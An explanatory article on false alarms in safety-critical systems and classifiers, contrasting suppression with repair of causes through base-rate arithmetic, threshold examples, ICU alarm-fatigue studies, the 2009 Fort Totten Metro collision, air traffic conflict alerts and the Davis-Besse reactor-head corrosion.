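# False alarms in safety-critical systems and classifiers: suppressing the symptom or repairing the cause

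## What a false alarm is and the two ways to stop it

An alarm system monitors for a hazardous condition and notifies someone when it appears. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm that sounds when the condition is absent. A missed alarm, or false negative, occurs when the condition is present but the system stays silent. Alarm systems in aircraft, reactors, railways and hospitals all make both errors, and so do classifiers. A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that assigns an input to a category such as hazard or harmless.

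When an alarm keeps sounding for no visible reason, people can either suppress it or repair the cause. Suppressing it means keeping it from sounding or from reaching anyone while the cause remains. Repairing the cause means fixing whatever sets the alarm off, whether that is in the plant, the sensor, the data or the detection rule. Both methods stop the false alarms, but a suppressed alarm may also stay silent when the hazard is real.

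### The alarm chain

An alarm results from a chain of steps, and a fault at any step can make it false. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for makers of large aircraft, treats the sensed condition, the sensor, the signal processing and the presentation to the crew as parts of a single alert function. BSI's *BS EN 62682* (2015), a standard for alarm systems in the process industries, describes a similar chain in which measurements and logic generate the alarm, a screen or panel conveys it, and an operator responds.

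The fire warning for an airliner engine, for example, depends on a chain of links. A heat-sensing element beside the engine changes its electrical resistance as it warms, and a processing unit converts the resistance into a temperature. A decision rule checks whether the temperature exceeds the alarm threshold. If it does, a lamp lights and the crew shut the engine down. The table gives an invented but ordinary fault for each link.

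| Link | Fault that leads to a false fire warning | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the world | Hot air from a leaking duct heats the sensing element; nothing is burning | Seal the duct |
| Sensor | Chafed wiring changes the resistance just as heat would | Replace the wiring |
| Signal processing | The unit converts resistance to temperature with the wrong calibration | Load the right calibration |
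| Decision rule | The threshold lies inside the engine's normal range on a hot day | Correct the threshold |
| Display | Crossed wires light the lamp of the other, healthy engine | Rewire the lamps |
| Human response | The crew read a warning for the left engine as one for the right | Redesign the labels and layout |

The last two rows each show a false alarm for one engine and a missed alarm for the other. The FAA guidance specifically states that a designer should leave no foreseeable way for a crew to mistake one engine's fire warning for another's.

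A repair acts on the faulty link, and suppression acts somewhere after it. If chafed wiring causes false fire warnings, engineers could suppress them by raising the threshold, adding a delay so that short signals never reach the lamp, disconnecting the bell, or telling crews to disregard the warning. Delays are routine enough that ISA (2024), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, lists delay times among the standard attributes of an alarm. All four measures leave the wiring chafed. They can also cause missed alarms, because each acts at a point that the signal of a real fire must pass through.

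As the table shows, suppression is attractive in practice because it needs no diagnosis. Disconnecting the bell silences the alarm whether the fault is in the duct, the wiring, the calibration or the threshold, while repair requires finding out which. But suppression can also hide a real problem, as when a leaking duct sets off the alarm without a fire and the leak goes unrepaired.

Suppression can still be legitimate, since a crew cannot replace a sensor in flight. The US certification rule that the FAA guidance explains requires a way to silence the attention-getting part of an alert when a failed alerting system interferes with safe flying. The guidance uses "suppress" only for alerts already showing and "inhibit" for logic that prevents an alert from appearing, for example when a crew deliberately lands with an unusual flap setting. Both are suppression in the wider sense, because they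 stop the alarm without changing what triggers it.

### False, nuisance and unexplained alarms

The word "false" has a narrower meaning in aviation than in statistics. The FAA defines a false alert as an incorrect or spurious alert caused by a failure of the alerting system, including its sensor. If the system works as designed but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, it is a nuisance alert. A smoke detector alarm set off by shower steam would be a nuisance alert under the FAA's definition, but a statistician would call it a false positive because there is no fire. Steam is also the standard household example of a benign signal, a harmless input that resembles the hazard to the detector.

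Outside aviation, a "nuisance" alarm is usually one that requires no action from the person who hears it, even if the alarm is correct. IEC (2020), an amendment to the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, gives the example of an alarm about a condition that the nurse or doctor already knows about. Its formal test is whether a panel of experts would agree that the alarm signal does more harm than the resulting action does good. The process industries' standard, as E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* reports it, also includes any alarm that fails to return to normal after the operator has taken the corrective action.

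If an alarm is correct but nobody needs it, a technician will find no broken sensor to repair. The mistake was deciding that the condition deserved an alarm, and the remedy may be to delete it. A Siemens white paper on alarm management (2021) states as a cardinal rule that an alarm should not exist if the operator does not need to respond.

In everyday use, people apply "false" more loosely than any of these definitions allow. An alarm sounds, someone looks around, sees nothing wrong and resets it, and the log records a false alarm. Calling the alert false in the FAA's sense requires finding a failure in the alerting system, and calling it a nuisance requires establishing that the system worked and the alert was unnecessary. The person who reset the alarm did neither. They looked for a cause and did not find one, which is much easier than showing that there was no hazard. Before anyone arrived,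 a loose connection may have closed again, or a leak may have stopped when the pressure fell.

"Unexplained" would be the accurate label for an alarm with no known cause. If an operator files every such alarm as false and some of them were real, the records will understate how often the alarm is right, which will make the case for suppressing it look stronger than it is.

### Why most alarms for a rare hazard are false

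Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. A low base rate (the share of monitored events that are real hazards) lowers the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real).

Suppose 1 event in 10,000 is a hazard, and a detector sounds for 99% of hazards and 1% of harmless events. Out of a million events, 100 are hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds for 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. There are about 100 false alarms for each real one, and the positive predictive value is just under 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same numbers to a medical test, where a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

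In general, write π for the base rate, s for the share of hazards that raise an alarm and q for the share of harmless events that do. Then

positive predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

When π is tiny, (1 − π) is close to 1 and q dominates the sum. Axelsson applied the formula to software that detects break-ins on a computer network. He assumed, using figures he presents as guesses, a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from attacks. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of alarms are real. If the software misses 30% of the attack records at the same false-alarm rate, the share falls only to about 58%.

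Losing almost a third of the detections barely affected the positive predictive value. A change that reduces false alarms by missing more real events can therefore look excellent when judged by positive predictive value.

The likelihood ratio, s/q, is a quick check on whether a detector is accurate enough for its base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-offending, shows that at a base rate of 1%, a tool has to flag true cases at 99 times the rate of other cases for half of its flags to be right. The detector in the example above has a ratio of 99, so half of its alarms would be real if 1 event in 100 were a hazard. If only 1 in 10,000 were, it would need a ratio of 9,999 for half of its alarms to be real.

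For the same reason, results from a test set can mislead. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. One of them, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, flagged 83.7% of the fabricated references and 41.1% of the valid ones. Just over half of the references were fabricated, so about 71% of its flags were correct. If only 2% were fabricated, the same two rates would make only about 4% of its flags correct, because far more of the references would be valid.

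Overall accuracy doesn't help either. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate and detect no real cases. If 1 event in 10,000 is a hazard, a disconnected alarm is 99.99% accurate.

### Moving the threshold and separating the curves

Many alarms compare a single number, such as a temperature, a vibration level or a classifier's score, with a threshold. Harmless events produce a range of values, and hazards produce another range that is usually higher. If the ranges overlap, no threshold can separate them perfectly.

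This example assumes both spreads are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width. In standard deviations, the usual unit of scatter, harmless events centre on 0 and hazards on 2. With the threshold at 1, halfway between, 15.9% of harmless events land above it and cause false alarms, and 15.9% of hazards land below it and go unnoticed.

After complaints about the false alarms, an engineer raises the threshold to 2. False alarms drop to 2.3% of harmless events, but the system now misses half of all hazards, because 2 is the centre of the hazard curve. A typical suppression like this one exchanges one kind of error for the other and leaves the overlap between the curves unchanged.

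A typical repair reduces the overlap between the curves. Suppose a technician fixes an electrical fault that had been adding noise to the readings, and this halves the scatter. The two centres stay where they were, but they are now 4 standard deviations apart instead of 2. The old threshold, still halfway between them, is now 2 standard deviations from each centre, so both error rates fall to 2.3%.

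| | Distance between the centres | Threshold | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| After raising the threshold | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| After separating the curves | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The suppression and the repair each cut false alarms from about 1,590 to about 230 per ten thousand harmless events, so the false-alarm column is the same for both. Engineers can't tell the two apart by counting false alarms, however long they count. The difference shows only in how the system responds to real hazards, which are rare.

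The positive predictive value does not distinguish the two methods either, because both raise it. With 1 hazard in 10,000 events, the original setting gives about 1,890 false alarms for each real one. Raising the threshold cuts that to about 455, but the system then misses half of the hazards. Separating the curves cuts it to about 233.

Some repairs, however, are threshold changes. The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the first pair of curves, with 1 hazard in 10,000 events, a threshold of 1 gives the lowest expected harm if one missed hazard is about as bad as 10,000 false alarms. If a missed hazard is only about as bad as 1,350 false alarms, the best threshold is 2. If the second figure is accurate, choosing 1 was a mistake. Moving the threshold to 2 corrects it, though the engineer still accepts more misses, knowingly and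 for a stated reason.

Compensating for a drifting sensor is harder to classify. If the sensor reads one unit too high for every event, both curves shift up by one, and half of the harmless events now set off the alarm. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 looks like a repair because it restores the original error rates exactly, but the sensor still reads too high. When a technician later installs an accurate sensor and leaves the threshold at 2, the system will miss half of all hazards, and the only visible sign will be fewer false alarms.

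In its medical standard, the IEC counts changing an alarm limit as a proper response when the limit does not suit the patient's state. It also warns that nuisance alarms can drive staff to choose inappropriate limits. The two adjustments look identical on the monitor, so a reasonable test is whether the patient's condition would have justified the new limit even if the alarm had never annoyed anyone.

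## The harm false alarms do if they are left alone

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it, so its protection is the share of hazards that set it off multiplied by the share of those alarms that people answer. In the previous section's threshold example, the detector sounded for 84.1% of hazards. If staff have tired of false alarms and answer only half of all alarms, they catch 42% of hazards. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers detection to 50%, but staff catch all of that 50% if they then answer every alarm. In that case, the higher threshold catches more hazards whenever the response rate at the old threshold is below about 59%.

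The case for cutting false alarms immediately, even by suppression, depends on whether people stop answering an alarm that is usually wrong and whether they start again once it improves.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the most detailed counts. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The study could include every patient because the ethics committee waived individual consent.

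The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. About 1.15 million were for heart rhythm, 0.61 million for a measurement, such as blood pressure, that was outside its limits, and 0.79 million for technical problems such as a loose electrode. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

Four nurse scientists used written criteria to judge whether 12,671 alarms for six types of serious heart rhythm were true or false. An alarm for asystole (no heartbeat) counted as false if, for example, the pressure in the patient's artery had not dropped, or if a heartbeat was visible in any of the seven electrocardiogram traces. The nurses agreed with one another 95% of the time and judged 88.8% of the alarms false, leaving about 1,400 true ones. Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of 168 true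 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to treat.

The 88.8% applies only to those six types, not to all 2.5 million alarms. Many of the others were correct but useless, such as repeated notices of atrial fibrillation in patients who had it continuously. The hospital had set that alarm to beep, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Some patients had false rhythm alarms because the heartbeat signal in one trace was too small for the monitor to count, and others because a pacemaker produced wide beats that resembled a dangerous rhythm. Brushing one's teeth can also set off a false alarm for a stopped heart.

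*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a usability study of bedside monitors, cites earlier research with similar counts, in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and intensive care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Counts from monitors also leave out many alarms from other equipment. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit, of which 199 came from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment.

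None of these counts shows that patients came to harm. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure what nurses did about them. The evidence of harm comes from investigations of individual deaths. In one case, which the US press publicised in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Staff develop alarm fatigue when large numbers of alarms, many of them false or irrelevant, desensitise them.

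Fatigued staff also switch alarms off. According to Drew and colleagues, clinicians sometimes silence alarms at the central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently, and the US Food and Drug Administration has warned of deaths that followed. If an organisation leaves its false alarms alone, tired staff may therefore suppress alarms themselves, without having worked out what they will miss.

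The source of the false alarms can also disable the monitor. If electrical noise from a poor electrode contact or a moving patient continues long enough, the monitors in the San Francisco study stop analysing heart rhythm. They signal this with another alarm, and until someone deals with that alarm, they will miss even a lethal rhythm.

### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people and sent 52 others to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced it to an automatic train control system that was no longer detecting the stopped train. Its report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), also describes an operations centre that was receiving about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week.

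A track circuit is an electrically separate section of track that detects trains. A transmitter at one end sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, a relay closes and the section registers as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay opens and the section registers as occupied. The design is meant to be fail-safe. If the signal is lost for any reason, the section registers as occupied and trains stop. The dangerous fault is when a signal reaches the receiver although a train is present.

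That fault developed in a 738-foot section called B2-304. An amplifier in the transmitter was producing unwanted pulses (parasitic oscillation), which travelled through the metal equipment rack into the receiver and resembled the proper signal. On 17 June a crew replaced the trackside part that feeds the signal into the rails. To get the circuit working again, they had to raise the transmitter's power setting from 30% to 55%, and at that level the pulses were strong enough to keep the relay closed. For the next five days the circuit missed almost every train that passed.

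When the circuit did not detect a train, the train received no speed command, which the onboard equipment treated as an order to stop. The trains got through because they coasted into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, train 214 entered B2-304 at only about 25 mph, because another train was close ahead, and stopped entirely inside the section. The section registered as vacant, so the system commanded the following train to accelerate to 55 mph. Its operator did not have a full view of the stopped train until she was 470 feet away. She applied the emergency brake, but her train could not stop in time.

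A computer in the operations centre compared neighbouring track circuits and raised an alarm when their readings were inconsistent. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that registered as occupied when no train was there, and about 3,000 for circuits that registered as vacant when a train should have been in them. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits accounted for most of both kinds. Many alarms came from "bobbing" circuits, which flickered between vacant and occupied with no train nearby and set off both alarms repeatedly.

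Because bobbing was so common, the Metro classed both alarms as minor. It did so even though one meant the system might have stopped detecting a train, which can lead to a collision, while the other meant it was detecting a train that did not exist, which mostly causes delay. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it.

The software also filtered out "ghost" trains that bobbing circuits created on the controllers' screens. If every sign of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the computer removed the train from the display without an alarm. It did this more than 1,000 times a week. Such a rule cannot distinguish a ghost from a real train that the circuits have stopped detecting.

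The computer would have raised an alarm each time it found B2-304 misreporting, so some of the minor alarms during those five days were correct warnings of a deadly fault. The NTSB judged that 8,000 alarms a week "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. But it did not conclude that alert controllers would have prevented the collision. It was unclear what the Metro required them to do about such an alarm, and their screens were not designed to warn of an imminent crash. There was a better chance to prevent the collision earlier, when someone who took that section's alarms seriously could have sent a technician to test it.

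The technicians who went there had also grown used to bobbing. B2-304 had bobbed since December 2007. The Metro opened a work order for it in February 2008 and closed it that September without recording what anyone had done, and the bobbing continued. After the work on 17 June 2009, the installation crew saw the circuit bobbing again. They watched two trains pass and noticed nothing wrong, though recorded data show that the circuit had failed to detect the first. The crew reported the bobbing before going off duty, and the maintenance centre opened another work order, but nobody acted on it before the accident.

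Soon afterwards a maintenance crew tested the circuit by laying a shunt, an electrical link that imitates a train's axle, across the rails near the transmitter. The circuit detected the shunt, and the crew took this as proof that the circuit was safe, even though they had seen it bobbing.

A better test already existed because the Metro had come close to the same accident four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train, then failed to detect the next train that stopped there. Each time, the operator of the train behind saw the danger and braked, stopping an estimated 50 feet short the first time and 20 feet short the second. Nobody reported the near-collisions to the engineers, one of whom learned of the incident only by overhearing a conversation.

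The engineers discovered that a faulty circuit could detect a shunt near either end and still miss one in the middle. On 19 June 2005 the Metro issued a bulletin requiring technicians to test the middle as well. The engineers also wrote a program that searched recorded data for sections shown as vacant sooner than a train could have left them, and recommended running it every month.

None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision knew about the 2005 test, and the Metro could find no records of the monthly checks. Investigators then placed a shunt in the middle of B2-304, and the circuit failed to detect it. The board listed the probable causes of the collision as the failure of the track-circuit equipment and the Metro's failure to adopt the improved test across the system.

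The 2005 investigation never established why the Rosslyn circuit had failed. The engineers suspected a short between two cables but could not confirm it, and they replaced every component. One engineer kept the old modules in his office. Investigators tested them in 2009 and found the same parasitic oscillation as at Fort Totten. Surviving records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988. Replacing its parts left the same defect in other circuits. In late 2009 technicians found oscillation of the Fort Totten type in 82 more circuits, and in eight of them it was strong enough to need correction under the Metro's new limit.

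By the definitions in the previous section, many of the Metro's alarms were not false. A bobbing circuit was malfunctioning, and its alarm was a nuisance only because the Metro had decided that bobbing did not matter. Fort Totten is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in the strict sense, but much stronger evidence of what happens when an organisation gets used to alarms it has not explained.

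### The cry-wolf effect in experiments

Psychologists call it a "cry-wolf" effect when false alarms make people respond more slowly to true ones, or not at all. An accident report can suggest such an effect but cannot isolate it, because so much else went wrong at the same time. Experimenters can isolate it by varying only the number of false alarms.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm, using terms from work by the researcher Joachim Meyer. Compliance is how people respond when the alarm sounds, and reliance is how they respond when it is silent. A nurse is complying when she goes to the bed at every alarm, and relying on the monitor when she leaves the patient unwatched because it is quiet.

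For someone who weighs the evidence perfectly, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of events without an alarm that are harmless. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and missed alarms would reduce only reliance.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; published in a journal in 2007) asked whether false alarms from an automated aid are worse than misses. False alarms lowered both compliance (trusting the alarm when it sounds) and reliance (trusting it when it is silent), while misses lowered only reliance.

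Other experiments give mixed evidence of this spillover. In simulated drone missions, compliance and reliance stayed largely separate. In another experiment, misses and false alarms each reduced both, though misses affected reliance more than compliance and false alarms did the reverse. False alarms reduced compliance in all the experiments. If they reduce reliance as well, they also do harm while the alarm is quiet, because an operator who distrusts the silence has to keep checking for the hazard and has less attention for other work.

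Both kinds of trust failed at Fort Totten. According to the NTSB, the controllers had too little reason to heed the alarms, while the operator of the moving train had probably learned to trust automatic control after many uneventful trips. When the system stopped detecting the train ahead and her speed command returned, she had no reason to doubt the command until she saw the other train.

People can learn from false alarms far more easily than from misses when the hazard is rare. Suppose again, as in the threshold example, that 1 event in 10,000 is a hazard.

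| Threshold | False alarms for each real alarm | Harmless silent events for each missed hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,890 | about 53,000 |
| 2 | about 455 | about 19,500 |

Raising the threshold makes an alarm about four times as likely to be real, and staff may well notice the difference. It also makes a hazard almost three times as likely to be present when the alarm is silent, but the negative predictive value only falls from 99.998% to 99.995%, a change nobody could detect from daily experience. In experiments the aid may be wrong up to 45% of the time, so participants see enough errors to adjust. People guarding against a rare hazard may see no misses for years, and suppression could raise their trust in the alarm even though it now misses more hazards.

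### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Field evidence from air traffic control complicates the laboratory result. A conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records surrounding 497 such alerts from five facilities. For each alert, it determined whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

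Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. A cry-wolf effect would have led controllers at facilities with more false alerts to ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. The researchers found neither, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. They concluded that the effect "appeared to be absent". Christopher Wickens was an author of both this study and the experiment with Dixon, so a rivalry between research groups does not explain the contrast.

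Air traffic controllers watch the same aircraft on radar, a source of information that participants in many experiments lack. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. For them, the alert is a second check on a danger they can see developing. But a nurse in another room may have no information about the patient's heart except the alarm, and the Metro controllers relied on the same faulty circuits to track the trains.

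Checking an alert also takes little effort for a controller, who only has to look at a screen already in view, while a nurse may have to leave one patient to check another. The false-alarm rates also differ. About half of the conflict alerts were true, compared with about one in nine of the rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues examined. People may tolerate an alarm that is right half the time but stop responding to one that is nearly always wrong.

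False alerts may have had an effect that the study did not detect. Since 47% of the alerts were false, about 260 were true, or roughly 50 per facility if they were evenly spread. A modest drop in response at one facility would be hard to detect in a sample that small. And when controllers acted before the alert, we can't tell how they would have responded to it if they had missed the conflict, which is when the alert matters most.

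Other measurements of controllers are harder to interpret. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports, were nuisances. The estimate was based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a jaded controller ignored could have been counted as a nuisance. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, most alerts received no response, but many were very brief. If a conflict disappears within seconds, a controller who does nothing may have judged the situation correctly.

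False alerts can do harm even if controllers still answer the true ones. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, studied a set of short-term conflict alerts. Expert reviewers judged nearly all of them to be false. One cause was misaligned position data from different sensors. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% reported reduced awareness of the traffic situation. These are self-reports from a small group and do not show that anyone missed a real conflict, but a study of response times could miss the effects the controllers reported.

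The evidence for reducing false alarms is strongest where most alarms are wrong, checking them takes effort, and the person has no other way to see the hazard. It does not favour any particular method of reducing them. Neither the hospital counts nor the controller data measure whether people responded better after false alarms were reduced, and neither source compares repair with suppression.

The Metro had already tried suppression. Automatic deletion spared controllers from handling thousands of minor alarms, but it did not make the remaining warnings more informative. After the collision, the NTSB supported the Metro's plan for a detection program with fewer false alarms and closer attention from engineers to the alarms it did raise. Repair could also have reduced the load considerably, because about 3% of the track circuits produced most of the alarms. To choose between suppression and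 repair, the Metro would have needed to know why those circuits bobbed, but it had closed a work order for B2-304 without recording the cause.

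## Finding out what the alarm is responding to

Because nobody had recorded a cause for B2-304, the next crew to see the circuit bobbing had to start the diagnosis from scratch. A diagnosis should end with a written statement of what sets off the alarm and the evidence for it. The remedy depends on the cause. A new sensor will not help if the threshold is wrong, and filtering out signals as harmless is dangerous if they come from a real hazard.

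### Four possible findings

Investigating a puzzling alarm can lead to four findings. There may be a real hazard that nobody has recognised yet. The sensor or its wiring may be faulty. The sensor may be accurate but the alarm rule wrong. Or the detector may be responding to a harmless event.

An unrecognised hazard may be one the designers did not have in mind. In the engine-fire example, the leaking duct is also a hazard, and an investigator who asks only whether there was a fire will miss it.

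Each finding implies other things that an investigator should be able to observe. The table gives invented examples for the same fire warning.

| Finding | Possible cause | What an investigator should see if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised hazard | A duct leaks hot air | Warnings come at high power; a second thermometer beside the sensing element also reads high; nearby parts show heat damage |
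| Faulty sensor | Wiring has chafed | Warnings come with vibration or rain; the second thermometer reads normal |
| Wrong rule | The threshold is too low for hot days | Other engines of the same type also warn on hot days; both thermometers agree, and the reading is normal for the weather |
| Harmless event | Heat collects around the engine after shutdown | Warnings come only in the minutes after shutdown; both thermometers read high; nearby parts are undamaged |

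A second thermometer exposes a faulty sensor because the two instruments disagree only when the sensor is faulty. Comparing their readings cannot distinguish a hazard from a harmless event, since the sensor works properly in both cases. To rule out a hazard, the investigator has to identify the event and show that it does no harm. Finding no damage is weaker evidence, because there may be damage where nobody has looked.

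### The steps of a diagnosis

1. Log each alarm with its circumstances. Record the time, the operating conditions, the readings of other instruments, any recent maintenance, and what people did before the alarm stopped. Log some occasions when the alarm stayed silent as well. If most warnings come in rain, that is a clue only if most silent days are dry.
2. Examine the physical evidence before cleaning or replacing anything. Wiping off a deposit or fitting a new part can end the alarm and destroy the trace of its cause.
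3. List the possible causes, with at least one for each of the four findings. Nobody will test a cause that is missing from the list.
4. State what each cause predicts before running a test. Several causes may produce the same main symptom, so look for a detail on which they differ, such as timing, location, colour or chemical composition.
5. Test the predictions that differ. A result that every cause predicts cannot shorten the list. If the alarm comes and goes, a normal result may mean only that the fault was absent at that moment.
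6. Write down what stays unexplained beside the cause that the investigation has accepted. If the alarm returns, the next investigator will know where that explanation was weakest.

The central rule in these steps appears in *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), a root cause report sent to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The rule is that engineers must consider every reasonable cause, and that each one must be "systematically proven or disproved until the cause is identified". FENOC gave its own handling of some clogged air filters at the plant as an example of failing to do this.

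### Davis-Besse: the clogged filters

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core, and the operators dissolve boric acid in it to help control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks, much of it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind as a fine powder. Some of the powder drifts through the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

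Two identical monitors sampled the containment air for signs of a leak. In each, a pump drew air through a particle filter, then a charcoal cartridge that caught radioactive iodine, and then a chamber for radioactive gases. Detectors measured the radioactivity at each stage. If the particle filter clogged, the air flow dropped and a low-flow alarm sounded. This alarm seemed to indicate a problem with the monitor itself, and a technician could end it by changing the filter.

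In 1992 the filters began to clog early with boric acid. The plant traced the acid to a leaking flange, a bolted pipe joint, on a vent line. The clogging ended after the plant repaired the flange, which was good evidence that the leak had caused it. The containment's air coolers, which had also collected white boric acid, returned to normal too.

The clogging came back in March 1999. Until then, staff had changed the filters about every 30 days as scheduled, not because they were full. From May 1999 to April 2001, the worse-affected monitor needed a new filter every one to three weeks. By April 2001 a filter lasted about three days, and by November 2001 staff were changing it roughly every other day. The decline was less steady than that, though. The system engineer's log, attached to FENOC's report, has entries for brown filters every day or two through much of May, June and July 1999.

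The brown colour was new, and the plant sent some filters to Southwest Research Institute, which reported in July 1999 that the deposit was mostly iron oxide, or rust. Boric acid contains no iron, so something made of iron or steel was corroding. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy concluded from the fineness of the particles that they probably came from a very small steam leak high in the containment. It also judged that they did not come from general corrosion of a bare metal surface, which turned attention away from the actual cause.

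Staff recognised at once that boric acid on the clogged filters pointed to a leak of reactor coolant, and they searched for the leak during shutdowns in 1999 and 2000. The most likely sources they found were leaking flanges on the control rod drives, which sit above the reactor's steel lid, or head. They repaired five of these flanges in 2000.

Meanwhile, they tried to relieve the symptom. In August 1999 they placed four large air filters in the containment, on the theory that the dust was left over from maintenance that spring. They saw no notable effect and removed the filters in October. Leftover dust should have dwindled even without the extra filters, so its persistence was evidence that something was still producing it.

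In April 2001 plant staff moved the air intake of the worse-affected monitor near the personnel hatch, and its filters lasted slightly longer. This was a clue to the location of the leak, because the original intake was closer to the outlet of a fan that ventilated the space around the control rod drives, and the new one was on the opposite side of the containment. FENOC made this connection in its 2002 investigation, while trying to explain why one monitor had clogged more than the other.

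On 2 November 2001 technicians replaced the charcoal cartridges in both monitors with empty ones, which took the iodine channels out of service and ended a frequent alarm. FENOC explained that defective fuel had made the coolant more radioactive and that leakage had also increased, so the iodine detectors often received more radiation than they could measure. When that happened, the monitor's other channels lost their alarms as well.

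Removing the charcoal was therefore more defensible than simply silencing a nuisance alarm. An iodine channel that disables the alarms beside it may do more harm than good, and FENOC later judged that the channel's readings could not have distinguished the leak being sought from any other coolant leak. But plant staff had explained only part of the saturation. They knew about the defective fuel but not the source of the growing leakage, and without the charcoal they lost one measure of how fast that leakage was growing.

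### What the inspectors found in March 2002

The plant shut down for refuelling in February 2002. Inspectors examined the 69 nozzles, which are metal tubes that pass through the reactor head, mostly for the control rods. Five had cracks, and three of those were leaking.

In March they found a cavity in the head beside nozzle 3, about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. Boric acid had corroded the steel through to the inner stainless-steel lining. Only that lining, about 0.3 inches thick on average there, held back coolant at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. FENOC's analysis did not predict that the head would fail in that condition, but the corrosion had been advancing for years without anyone knowing.

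FENOC inferred that the boric acid on the filters had come from the leaking nozzles and that the ventilation fan had spread it. The corroding head also explains the rust. Of the four findings, this was an unrecognised hazard. The alarms had correctly indicated low air flow, and the material blocking the filters was evidence that the reactor head was corroding.

The table sets out the sources that the plant or the later investigators considered, and how each fits the evidence in FENOC's report.

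| Suggested source | What it could explain | What it could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge from the pressurizer safety valves, after a change to their piping in late 1998 | Boric acid on the filters and coolers | Clogging continued after the plant modified the piping in May 1999 |
| Dust left over from maintenance in spring 1999 | Particles in the air | Four air filters running for two months made no notable difference |
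| Magnetic powder used in metal inspections | Iron in the deposit | The laboratory analysis ruled it out |
| Wear in two failed air-circulation fans | Iron in the deposit | Particles were the wrong size, and iron kept appearing long after both fans had stopped |
| Leaking flanges on the control rod drives | Boric acid on the filters and the head | Water from a flange leak would not pass through carbon steel and pick up rust; clogging continued after the 2000 repairs |
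| Leaking nozzles in the head | Boric acid, rust, and heavier clogging near the fan outlet | The air coolers stopped needing frequent cleaning after May 2001, although the leak was probably still growing |

Davis-Besse was right to repair its leaking flanges but wrong to treat the leaks as a sufficient explanation. The explanation was plausible because flanges had leaked at the plant for years, a leaking flange had been the cause in 1992, and inspectors could see that some were leaking in 2000. But in July 1999, before the plant settled on the flanges, the laboratory had reported rust, which a flange leak could not produce. FENOC found no sign of an aggressive search for the source of the iron after the laboratory ruled out the magnetic powder as the source.

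Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Deposits on the head were white in 1996, a mixture of red and white in 1998, and red and hard in 2000. Boric acid is normally white, and red indicates metal oxide. During the 2000 outage, an engineer new to the plant supervised the cleaning and ran out of time before all the acid was off. The official response to one problem report from that outage blamed the flanges and discussed no other source.

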